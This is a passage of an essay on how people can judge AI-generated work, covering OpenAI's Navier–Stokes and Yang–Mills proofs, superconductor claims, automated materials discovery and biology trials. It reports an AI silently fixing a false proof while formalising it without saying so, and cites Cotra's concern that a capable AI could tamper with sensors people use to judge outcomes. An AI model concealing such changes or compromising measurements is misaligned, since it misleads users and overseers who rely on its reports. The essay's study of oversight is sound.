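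Formal proof still makes the judge's job much smaller, because comparing one theorem and its definitions with the original problem is usually far less work than following a long proof. People can also make that comparison without trusting the proof's author.

### Written proofs, short and long

Without a formal version, someone has to read the argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a two-line example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. The theorem is true, but the proof is wrong because the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0 the expression equals 1, while the proof's factorisation gives −1. A careful reader will find the error within a minute or so, but a hurried one might miss it because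 the conclusion is true and the algebra looks familiar.

AI models have often written proofs of this kind. In *Gödel Test*, Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi (2025) tested GPT-5 on five fairly simple conjectures from their own field, combinatorial optimisation. It produced nearly correct proofs for the three easier ones, including one that refuted what Feldman and Karbasi had expected, and failed on the other two. Five problems are too few to estimate a rate, and it takes a specialist to find what is missing from a "nearly correct" proof. *BrokenMath*, by Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev (2025), came closer to measuring a rate by altering competition problems so that the statements to prove were false. GPT-5 did best of the models tested, but still accepted the false statement 29% of the time.

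All of those proofs had to be wrong, but the experiment doesn't show how many would have fooled a mathematician. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer models are much better at mathematics. They probably produce fewer false proofs, but the ones they do produce may be harder to spot, and neither experiment measured that.

Reading is a much less reliable check on long proofs. Suppose each page has a 1% chance of containing a mistake that ruins the argument, independently of the other pages. A 10-page proof is then sound with probability about 90%, a 166-page proof with probability about 19%, and a 1,147-page proof with probability about 1 in 100,000. If the chance per page is 0.1%, the figures are 99%, 85% and 32%. The independence assumption is crude, and mathematicians can often repair a mistake once they find it. But a reader will be more tired by the end of a thousand-page proof,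 and has much less reason to trust it than a ten-page proof by the same author.

OpenAI published proofs of both those longer lengths in 2026.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f, div u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (how strongly friction smooths out the motion) and f is an external force such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Since Jean Leray's work in 1934, mathematicians have wanted to know whether a smooth motion always stays smooth, or whether the velocity can "blow up" by growing without limit in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so a blow-up would mean that the equations no longer described a real fluid.

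On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a blow-up can happen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 AI agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version.

The proof constructs a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as its core shrinks. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed becomes unbounded at a definite moment although its total energy stays finite. The construction starts with a chosen velocity and pressure, then defines the force f as whatever the left-hand side of the equation gives for them. Nearly any motion "solves" the equations this way, so the hard part is keeping f smooth. The separate terms on the left become enormous, and they have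 to cancel almost exactly for f to stay smooth.

The written proof in OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* is 166 pages long. The paper includes a physical description and an 18-page outline, but specialists found it very hard to read. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster, who works on the same equations at New York University, calls it terribly written. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complains that it doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea leads to another.

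Few mathematicians think the result is wrong, though. Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the Lean code had compiled as expected and that the community seemed to accept the result on that basis. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reported on the first day that Lean "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* says that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to rely on the company's claim.

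The case therefore gives the 2021 reply less support than it seems to. Mathematicians believe the theorem, but mostly because of an outcome test. With human feedback alone, meaning only their own opinion of the 166 pages, they would probably still be unsure. The text looked bad to its judges although its conclusion appears to be right, which is the reverse of the error that worried Wentworth. Raters choosing between this proof and a more readable but mistaken one might well have preferred the mistaken one.

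### Whether it answered the intended question

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Under the official statement, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, a solver can prove any one of four claims. Claims A and B are that the fluid's motion always stays smooth when there is no external force, either in unbounded space (A) or in a periodic setting, where the motion repeats across space (B). Claims C and D are that smoothness can break down in those same two settings when an external force is allowed. OpenAI proved C and D. The documentation in *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's repository for the Lean code, describes the two formal theorems in the same terms.

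But proving C doesn't disprove A. A fluid left to itself could always move smoothly even if a carefully designed force can make it blow up. Most specialists wanted to know about the fluid left to itself. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepts that OpenAI has settled the prize question but thinks the more important one is still open (Howlett, 2026, *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*). Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach that uses a force, answers that every fluid we know of is under some external force, so including one makes sense.

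Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) posted *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, which makes the gap between the two problems clearer. They considered any solution that shares two features of OpenAI's vortex: its average around the axis grows only at certain rates, which differ between directions, and the flow near the centre is exactly symmetric around that axis. They proved that such a solution can't blow up if the force is zero, or if it is real analytic and stays under control up to the critical moment. The values of a real analytic function in any small region determine it everywhere. OpenAI's force is smooth but not real analytic, because it is exactly zero outside a bounded region.

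The proof uses this rigidity. If the force is analytic, the velocity is also analytic at each earlier time, so symmetry near the centre extends to the whole neighbourhood. Constantin and colleagues then show that a fully symmetric flow with those growth rates stays bounded.

Howlett concludes that OpenAI's method can never solve the unforced problem. That is slightly stronger than the theorem, which applies only to constructions with both the exact symmetry and the growth rates. Someone might keep much of the method and give up one of these. But nobody can get an unforced blow-up by adjusting OpenAI's construction to remove the force while keeping both.

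Howlett also says the AI found and exploited a loophole. This seems unfair, since OpenAI gave claims C and D to some groups of agents and A and B to others, and its announcement mentions the force openly. C had been an option in Fefferman's statement for 26 years. The mismatch arose because people wrote down a question slightly different from the one most of them cared about, and they had little reason to notice until somebody answered it. Wentworth's fusion example involved the same kind of gap between a request and what people want, although here the gap harmed nobody and specialists saw it almost at once. No formal check could have revealed the gap, because the Lean theorem correctly states the claim that OpenAI set out to prove.

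### The Lean proof and the paper

In October, Bastounis and colleagues, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, showed that Lean had checked a different argument from the one in the 166 pages. People had tended to assume that Lean had checked the pages themselves.

One mismatch is in Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution of a simpler equation, NG = F, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction and F is a function on a two-dimensional periodic surface. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m can take. Then the paper and the Lean code give:

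paper: ‖G‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖G‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The constants C and K depend on m but not on F. The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of F. This is because the two proofs sum an infinite series of waves differently. Solving for G can multiply the wave with frequency k by roughly (1 + |k|). The paper uses four extra derivatives, which leaves terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³, and their sum over all two-dimensional frequencies is finite. The Lean proof uses an existing result that requires terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻⁴, so it needs one more derivative. The paper's quoted reasoning looks sound on this point, but nobody has shown that Lean checked it.

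The other, larger mismatch is in the proof that two solutions must coincide. The paper bounds a quantity involving the pressure using only the size of the velocity difference. The Lean version's bound also depends on the size of that difference's gradient, and its proof avoids a known theorem that the paper cites. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, whereas the paper's holds at almost every moment. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare.

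They explain how this can happen without anyone intending it. To turn a written proof into Lean, an AI drafts a version, checks whether it compiles, and revises it until it does. Nothing in that loop rewards staying close to the original, and if the original contains a mistake, the AI can only succeed by departing from it. When they gave GPT-6 Astra the false factorisation described earlier and asked for a Lean version, it supplied the correct factors without saying so and returned a valid proof of the theorem. A user could easily have taken this as confirmation that the original was right.

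Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replies that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That may well be right. The theorem would then be as secure as before, but the 166 pages would be an ordinary unrefereed manuscript.

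This matters for anyone who builds on the paper's intermediate results. Constantin and colleagues, for example, list the statements they take from the manuscript to connect their theorem with OpenAI's vortex, and say they don't claim to have verified the construction. A mathematician who cites the lemma with four derivatives can't rely on the Lean proof, which is for a version with five.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation into Lean is, in general, harder than any computational problem, because resolving an ambiguity in a text can require solving arbitrarily hard mathematics. Like the undecidability of the halting problem, this is a claim about the general case, and it gives little guidance on a particular text. They themselves compared two bounds, and GPT-6 Astra identified each discrepancy in a little over three minutes when they pointed it to the passage. Translating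 the Lean proof back into English doesn't avoid the difficulty, because someone then has to check that translation too.

### What people have learned from it

By late September, James Maynard of the University of Oxford thought it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from the proof. He told NPR that finding an answer was never the only point of the problem. Gómez-Serrano thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

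Mathematicians have made some use of OpenAI's papers. Within days, Constantin and colleagues identified the features of the vortex that matter for their theorem. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), which concerns flow through porous material, models its method directly on another OpenAI manuscript. That manuscript claims a blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. In November, *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) tested four proposed warning signs of a blow-up against OpenAI's example, though with leading-order calculations rather than complete proofs. So "humanity learned nothing" was too strong even as a provisional verdict. But these papers use only parts of OpenAI's work, and people can reuse a construction without understanding why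 the whole proof succeeds.

An engineer who only wants to know whether a program is correct may not need to understand the proof. But many mathematicians mainly want that understanding, so for them a valid proof that nobody can follow is a poor answer. A judge who reads only the Lean output can't tell whether people can follow the proof.

### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

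These unformalised manuscripts are a better test of the claim that what looks right is right, because readers have nothing else to go on. They are also the manuscripts people are least likely to read. At two weeks each, a specialist would need almost 28 years to read all 722. Readers will start with the most surprising results, and a surprising theorem is more likely than a routine one to have a false proof, so a published error rate for the whole batch would not settle how much to trust those results.

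On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves spread out. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the proof would also settle the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Mathematicians had already proved it in up to three dimensions. OpenAI released the text directly for researchers to examine. Reports of the announcement mention no Lean proof, so confidence in this result seems to depend on specialists reading the proof.

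Another result, if it holds, disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. A satisfying setting is easy to check, but ETH says that deciding whether one exists takes, in the worst cases, time that grows at least as fast as 2^(δn) for some fixed δ greater than zero. Researchers have assumed ETH in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems are hard. OpenAI claims an algorithm whose time grows more slowly than any such exponential but still faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP stays open.

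Enter.co reports that the model found the proof on 16 October and that OpenAI verified it in Lean the next day. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one that still refutes ETH. As with the Navier–Stokes lemma, the formal check covers the conclusion most people care about but not the sharper claim in the text.

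Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate ETH, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. They have said that nobody should take their involvement as certification. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, feels vindicated. Impagliazzo would rather a person had found the proof and could explain how they thought of it. He also worries that people will be left mainly to verify what AI discovers.

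### Yang–Mills

The remaining October claim, that Yang–Mills theory exists, has proved the hardest for all three kinds of check. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the model had written its proof by 9 September, but the work was so long and complex that OpenAI waited for the Lean version, which was finished on 16 October. The Lean version took more than five weeks, compared with 17 hours for Navier–Stokes. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages and the Lean code to about a million lines.

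OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross, who at first kept it private. On 10 November they accepted the result. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that the formal theorem corresponded to the problem, but they said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. They relied on Lean to check that the argument was valid and on their own judgement of what the statement meant. This is a sensible way for people to judge an AI that can outdo them at proving theorems, but it depends almost entirely on whether they judged the statement correctly.

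Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a persistent critic of hype in physics, thinks the result has been oversold on this point. A weak existence argument builds a sequence of approximations to the theory and shows that at least some of them approach a limit, but it may leave much about that limit unknown. The official problem statement, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes such arguments unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit (2026) argues that OpenAI proved only weak existence, and that the claim to have solved part of the prize problem is therefore extremely misleading.

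Jaffe is on the committee, and Witten told Mint that the proof is a very important milestone, so the two people who wrote the exclusion evidently don't share Woit's contempt. Their views don't answer his objection, which depends on what the formal theorem establishes about the limit. Someone has to compare a million lines' worth of definitions with a sentence in English, and experts can disagree about whether the two match even when they agree that every step of the proof is valid. Nobody disputes that the mass gap remains open, and Witten guesses that a proof of it is far off.

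In late November, after complaints about the secrecy, the committee released all 1,147 pages. According to Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), the committee's reviews of the Yang–Mills material mainly confirm that the Lean version agrees with the written claims. The released pages also include claims about quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks, and what OpenAI had called a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics. Woit finds the reviews of these claims very incomplete. He also points out that the supposed completion has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs, so he thinks it has nothing to do with that model even if the mathematics is right.

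Woit nevertheless accepts that mathematics has one advantage. He told a commenter that if an AI-written paper has a Lean-verified proof of something new and important, readers know that the paper contains something worthwhile and may be willing to look for it. He sees no such reason to read through long AI-written papers that propose new theories of physics, because language models are so good at producing work that only looks valuable.

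## Physics and chemistry: what measurement settles

Physics has no equivalent of Lean, but physicists can often make what has been proposed and measure it. The 2021 reply relied on this when it gave a room-temperature superconductor as its example. At the time, *Nature* had published a human team's claim to have made one and hadn't yet retracted it. Another claim excited a lot of people for a few weeks in 2023. No AI proposed either material, but both cases show what a bad answer to the commenter's request could look like and how people would find out that it was bad.

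### How to recognise a superconductor

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance below a critical temperature. To test for this, a physicist sends a current I through a sample, measures the voltage V between two points on it, and calculates the resistance as R = V/I. In a superconductor, V is zero while current flows, but no instrument can measure exactly zero, so the physicist can establish only that V is too small to detect. A cracked or patchy sample can also give a misleadingly low voltage, because the current may bypass the voltage contacts. If the resistance falls sharply on cooling but doesn't reach zero, the cause may be an impurity whose crystal structure changes at that temperature.

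A superconductor also pushes magnetic fields out of its interior as it cools through the critical temperature. A material's susceptibility χ is defined by M = χH, where H is the applied field and M is the magnetisation it produces. Complete expulsion means χ = −1. Pyrolytic graphite, a layered form of carbon, has a χ of only about −0.0004, yet it can float over a strong magnet, as *LK-99 in retrospect* points out. The post also mentions that iron filings can stand up on a magnet, so a flake that half-levitates, with one edge still touching the magnet, may just be slightly magnetic. A video of a floating sample is therefore weak evidence of superconductivity. Zero resistance and a χ near −1 in the same sample, at the same temperature, would be very strong evidence.

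### LK-99

On 22 July 2023, a Korean team released two papers claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, superconducts at ordinary pressure up to about 400 K (127 °C). According to *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023), the team's main evidence was a video of a partly levitating sample, strong repulsion by magnets that changed abruptly near 400 K, a sharp drop in resistance near the same temperature, and sudden jumps in voltage as they varied the current.

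Some readers found this convincing. On 30 July, a commenter quoted in *My current LK99 questions* thought a voltage graph showed superconductivity, because the voltage seemed to stay near zero until the current reached a critical value. Theorists soon published favourable calculations. *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (2023) cites several theory papers on "flat bands", ranges of states in which electrons barely move and so interact strongly. Flat bands make superconductivity somewhat more plausible, but many materials that have them don't superconduct. By August, *The 2023 Development of Room-Temperature Ambient-Pressure Superconductor* (2023) was discussing what the discovery could mean for power systems. It cited one of the favourable calculations and another group's report of zero resistance at 110 K (−163 °C).

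Meanwhile, other laboratories made the material. About a week after the announcement, Kumar, Karn and Awana (2023) reported in *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* that they had followed the published heat treatment and found no sign of bulk superconductivity at room temperature. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Experimental Evidence for Possible Superconductivity in LK99* that their sample had the resistance of an insulator and didn't expel magnetic fields.

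The Korean team's own measurements still needed an explanation. Their sample contained copper sulfide (Cu₂S) as an impurity. *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S* (2023) tested copper sulfide by itself and mixed with LK-99, and attributed the apparent superconducting transition to an abrupt change in the impurity's crystal structure. Guo, Li and Jia traced the half-levitation of similar samples to ordinary ferromagnetism. By November, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* had concluded with confidence that LK-99 is not a room-temperature superconductor.

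Many physicists doubted from the start that LK-99 was a superconductor. The sharp drop in resistance was a real measurement, but it was poor evidence of superconductivity in a sample with that impurity. People resolved the question by making new samples, measuring more than one property, and testing the impurity separately. They could do this within weeks because the recipe was public and needed no extreme pressure. If an AI had proposed LK-99 and physicists had judged it only by reading the papers and the favourable calculations, some would have approved it, and the rest would have had trouble proving them wrong.

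### The Dias retractions

The claims of Ranga Dias, then a physicist at the University of Rochester, took much longer to resolve. In October 2020, *Nature* published his group's report that a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen superconducts at 15 °C under 267 gigapascals, about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. Reaching such pressures requires squeezing a tiny sample between diamonds, which few laboratories can do. *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022.

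In March 2023 *Nature* published a second claim from the group, this time at modest pressure. South China Morning Post's *US team retracts bombshell superconductor study after Chinese researchers challenge findings* describes the material, made of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen, as supposedly superconducting at about 21 °C. *Nature* retracted the paper in November, after eight of its eleven authors requested it. Retraction Watch's *Superconductor researcher loses fifth paper* (2024) puts the researcher's retractions at five by June 2024.

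Dias denied misconduct. A statement on his behalf, reported in Rochester Beacon's *Journal retracts second article led by UR physicist* (2023), stood by the paper's conclusions and said he would resubmit it to another journal. An early university inquiry found no evidence against him, but a later one concluded in 2024 that he had committed research misconduct.

One finding from the later investigation is especially relevant to judging proposals. When physicists measure a weak magnetic signal, they subtract the background produced by the apparatus:

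published signal = measured signal − background

A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article quotes a withdrawal notice for a related preprint. According to the notice, the investigators thought someone had most probably run this calculation backwards, adding the background to the published curve to produce the "measured" data. So if the referees had asked for the raw measurements, they could have been given data calculated from the published curve.

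A reported measurement is only a claim until somebody else can repeat it. This matters for AI as well, since a model can easily write a table of resistances without measuring anything. Physicists who read closely did catch some of the problems. Jorge Hirsch was the first to question peculiarities in the 2020 data, and in 2022 James Hamlin of the University of Florida alleged that a 2021 paper reused data from Dias's thesis about a different material. An investigation by *Nature*'s news team, summarised by Inside Higher Ed, found that Dias's graduate students had also repeatedly raised concerns and that both the university and the journals had handled the case badly.

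The superconductor example therefore supports the 2021 reply on the broad reading of human feedback, where judges can have the material made and tested. On the narrow reading, it is closer to a counterexample, because expert referees approved the 2020 and 2023 papers before publication. We can't use it to estimate how often such failures happen, since famous failures are a biased sample of everything that referees approve.

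### GNoME and the A-Lab

AI's proposals in chemistry are mostly lists of crystals that should exist. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME system added hundreds of thousands of them to the existing databases. To decide whether a crystal should be stable, researchers calculate its energy with density functional theory, an approximate form of quantum mechanics, and compare it with the alternatives:

margin = energy of the crystal − lowest energy of any mixture of other phases with the same overall composition

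A phase here is any substance with its own crystal structure. If the margin is negative, the calculation predicts that the crystal won't break up into other substances. With machine learning, this search takes much less computation, but the prediction still depends on which other phases someone has included in the comparison. The prediction also applies at absolute zero, whereas chemists make crystals in furnaces at high temperatures.

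*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's candidates were at once new, credible and useful. Their expert judgment, made without synthesizing the crystals, was harsher than the AI's own score.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, went further and made its candidate materials. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) describes how it works. Calculations are used to select targets that should be stable, language models trained on the chemical literature propose recipes, and robots mix and heat the powders. Software then identifies the product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, the set of angles at which a crystal scatters X-rays. If the first recipe fails, the system proposes a better one. In 2023 the team reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

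The dispute that followed was mostly about disorder. A calculation gives each element its own positions in the crystal, but in the real product two elements may share positions at random. The disordered version is often a known material. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data in 2024 and concluded that none of the 41 compounds was new. They thought that about two-thirds were probably known disordered materials and that chemists had already reported most of the others.

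The A-Lab team responded with a correction in 2026. They now claimed 36 successes from 57 targets, counted partly disordered versions as successes, and explained that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, they upheld 36 of 40 reported successes and marked the other four as inconclusive. This doesn't really refute Leeman and colleagues, because a compound can be new to the platform but already known to chemists. The robots did make materials, and the X-ray patterns are real. The disagreement is partly about what the patterns show and partly about what the team had set out to find. Running the robots again would not resolve the second part.

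### How often predicted compounds form

James Hamlin, who had questioned Dias's data, co-authored a paper reporting a stricter test, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose 34 compounds that three large databases list as stable or nearly so. These databases are computed lists like GNoME's, though not all of their entries come from AI. The researchers melted the elements together with an electric arc, annealed some samples for a week at 1000 °C, and took X-ray patterns.

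Eight of the 34 formed an ordered crystal at the intended composition, though two of those had a different structure from the predicted one. Ten others formed disordered relatives of the prediction, one formed another kind of mixture, eleven separated into several substances, and four gave patterns that the researchers couldn't interpret. Three of the eight ordered crystals were already known, which the researchers discovered only when they searched the literature more thoroughly, because X-rays can't show whether a compound has been reported before. By their strictest standard, only three of the 34 were new: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si.

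Di Gianluca and colleagues also review earlier tests, with widely varying results:

| Test | Attempted | Made | New to chemists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues, one chemical family | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues, sulfides and selenides | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A-Lab, after the correction | 57 | 36 | None, on Leeman and colleagues' analysis of the original 41 |
| Prein and colleagues, database targets | 16 | 7 | 1 |
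| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

The rows use different definitions of success, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between the top row and the rest is probably meaningful. Gautier and colleagues stayed within a family of compounds that chemists understand well, and many of their targets had large predicted margins. Proposals that looked good to people who knew the family nearly always worked, so something like the 2021 reply may hold there, though it holds much less well across chemistry as a whole.

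AI systems that invent crystals have had similar trouble with novelty. The 2025 paper on MatterGen, Microsoft's generative model, reported the synthesis of one of the model's proposals, a disordered form of TaCr₂O₆. Chemists had already made it in 1971.

Better screening could improve these numbers. Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that all eight successes were among the eleven targets that had a low predicted chance of disorder, a negative margin in one database, and a structure that was mechanically stable in a separate simulation. However, they noticed this pattern in the same 34 results they used to measure it, so a fresh set of targets would probably do worse than eight out of eleven.

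Measurement works best when an AI can get many results quickly. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes Rainbow, a set of four robotic modules that carried out 3,648 syntheses of perovskite nanocrystals, tiny crystals that emit light. Rainbow optimised how efficiently the crystals emit light and how pure the colour is, at six target colours, and then scaled production up 30-fold. People could judge the recipe by these measurements, without having to find an explanation of it convincing. Many other materials are harder to work with this way, and *Generative design of inorganic materials* names high-temperature synthesis and multi-step processes as obstacles.

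### Where measurement runs out

Some measurements can't distinguish the possibilities that matter. Two of Di Gianluca and colleagues' targets contain iron and cobalt, whose atoms scatter X-rays almost identically. Arranging the two elements in the predicted order would add lines to the X-ray pattern with at most 0.04% of the intensity of the strongest line. Ordered and disordered models fit the data equally well, so the researchers can't say whether the predicted crystals formed. Another test, such as neutron scattering, might show which model is correct.

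Other predictions may be impossible to test in practice. In a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium, the molybdenum and iridium are predicted to take up separate positions, but they were still mixed after a week at 1000 °C. The predicted order may be wrong, or it may be stable only at lower temperatures, where atoms move too slowly to arrange themselves. In the second case, the calculation may be right even though experiments may never confirm it. Comparing calculations doesn't help much either, because 14 of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database are stable according to one and unstable according to another.

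Fundamental theories can be even harder to judge. Physicists would probably need particle energies about 10¹⁵ times higher than those of the Large Hadron Collider to probe quantum gravity directly. Judges can check a theory's mathematics and see whether it contradicts known results, but many theories that contradict each other could pass both checks. Even a formal proof that a theory's mathematics is sound wouldn't show whether the theory describes nature.

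Anthropic's *Vibe physics* describes a physicist who asked leading models to write a theoretical paper predicting details of collisions between electrons and positrons. They all failed when he gave them the whole task at once, so he tried coaching a model through it. He had deliberately chosen a calculation he was confident he could do himself, and the paper was to include comparisons with earlier results and simulations. This is a sensible way to start, but it doesn't test the case where the model knows more than its judge.

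People without that expertise are much easier to mislead. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* addresses readers who have become convinced, with a chatbot's help, that they have made a major discovery. It tells them to look for ways their hypothesis could be false, write down their predictions, and only then gather data. It also warns that they may design an experiment their idea can't fail. This advice doesn't help when no feasible experiment could test the theory, and a layperson then has little evidence beyond how convincing the theory sounds.

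Measurements are also reliable only if nobody has interfered with the instruments. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra accepts that a good outcome is usually easier to recognise than to produce, but she expects this to stop helping eventually, because a sufficiently capable AI could compromise the cameras and sensors that people use to judge outcomes. When a robotic laboratory proposes a material, makes it and interprets the data, one automated system controls every stage. None of the disputes about the A-Lab involved tampering. Still, another laboratory could repeat its work with separate equipment, and this precaution would be more valuable with a more capable system.

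### A superconductor and a refrigerant

The four questions from the discussion of checking and finding have encouraging answers for a material claimed to superconduct at ordinary pressure. The specification is short: zero resistance and expulsion of magnetic fields, in the same material, above a stated temperature. Outcome tests cover all of it if the sample is pure enough. Other laboratories can repeat them within weeks, as they did for LK-99, and a failed sample wastes little more than furnace time. The answers are less encouraging if the material needs pressures that few laboratories can reach, or if the judge really wants a cheap, flexible wire that stays superconducting at high currents. But a laboratory can test each of those extra requirements.

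A new refrigerant is much harder to judge, even though its basic chemistry is simple. Around 1930, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) looked excellent. Earlier refrigerants could poison people or catch fire, and the chemist Thomas Midgley showed that CFCs did neither by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it. His tests were fair, but the specification left out what would happen to the gas high in the atmosphere, much as the request for a fusion generator left out bombs. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone there.

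If an AI proposed a refrigerant today, chemists would know to ask about ozone and global warming. They could measure how well it cools, whether it burns and its short-term toxicity. They would have to estimate its effects on the atmosphere from laboratory reaction rates and computer models, since the full outcome would take decades to appear. They could test only for harms that somebody had thought of, and recalling the product wouldn't undo a mistake. One of the most widely used CFCs stays in the atmosphere for about a century, so some of the gas that leaked from refrigerators in the 1950s is still there.

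## Biology and medicine: slow and partial tests

Many questions in biology are more like judging the refrigerant than the superconductor. The commenter who answered Wentworth in 2021 was much less confident that good-looking solutions work in biology, but didn't explain why. The most likely reasons are that living things vary, the effects people care about can take years to appear, and researchers have to measure something else in the meantime.

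A drug that is harmless in one species can be dangerous in another. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. Their dose was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated, but within hours all six were critically ill with failing organs. They all survived. Researchers later found that some human immune cells carry the molecule TGN1412 binds to, while the matching monkey cells lack it, so more monkey experiments of the same kind would only have made the drug look safer.

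### A diet and a paper

Wei's diet of only bison and broccoli takes one sentence to propose. Suppose that 5% of people on an ordinary diet have a heart attack within five years, and that the new diet would cut this to 4%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group in a trial needs about

n = 7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700 people

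The constant 7.84 comes from the 80% power and the 5% significance level. Over 13,000 people would have to follow their assigned diets for five years, and few would keep to a diet of bison and broccoli that long. The Spanish PREDIMED trial followed about 7,400 people for nearly five years to test Mediterranean diets. The researchers retracted their 2013 paper in 2018, after finding that staff hadn't assigned everyone to a diet at random, and published a new analysis with similar results and more cautious wording. A rater judging health advice, as in Cotra's original question, has no such trial evidence for a new diet.

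A scientific paper at least comes with data, but Wentworth doubted that he could judge his imagined FoxO paper, from the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, by its text alone. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a fraction r of the ideas that researchers test in some field are true, and that an experiment detects a true effect with probability w. If 5% of false ideas also pass the significance test, then

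probability that a significant result is true = wr / (wr + 0.05(1 − r))

If 10% of the ideas being tested are true and a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true one, a finding that is significant at the 5% level has a 64% probability of being true. If the study's chance of detection is only 20%, that probability falls to 31%. Papers on the two studies can report the same level of significance and be equally honest and well written. To judge either finding, the reader also has to know how often ideas like it turn out to be true, which the paper can't establish.

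Papers often don't explain how to repeat the work. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, but couldn't write a complete protocol for any of the experiments without asking the original authors. It repeated 50 of them and reported in 2021 that, for positive results, the median effect was 85% smaller than in the original papers.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more optimistic. It groups biology with physics and computer science as fields where human evaluation has a "decent track record", or at least a better one than in philosophy and futurism. This doesn't really conflict with Wentworth's example, because biologists built that record by repeating each other's experiments in laboratories and dropping claims that failed, while Wentworth was talking about a reader with one paper.

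### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

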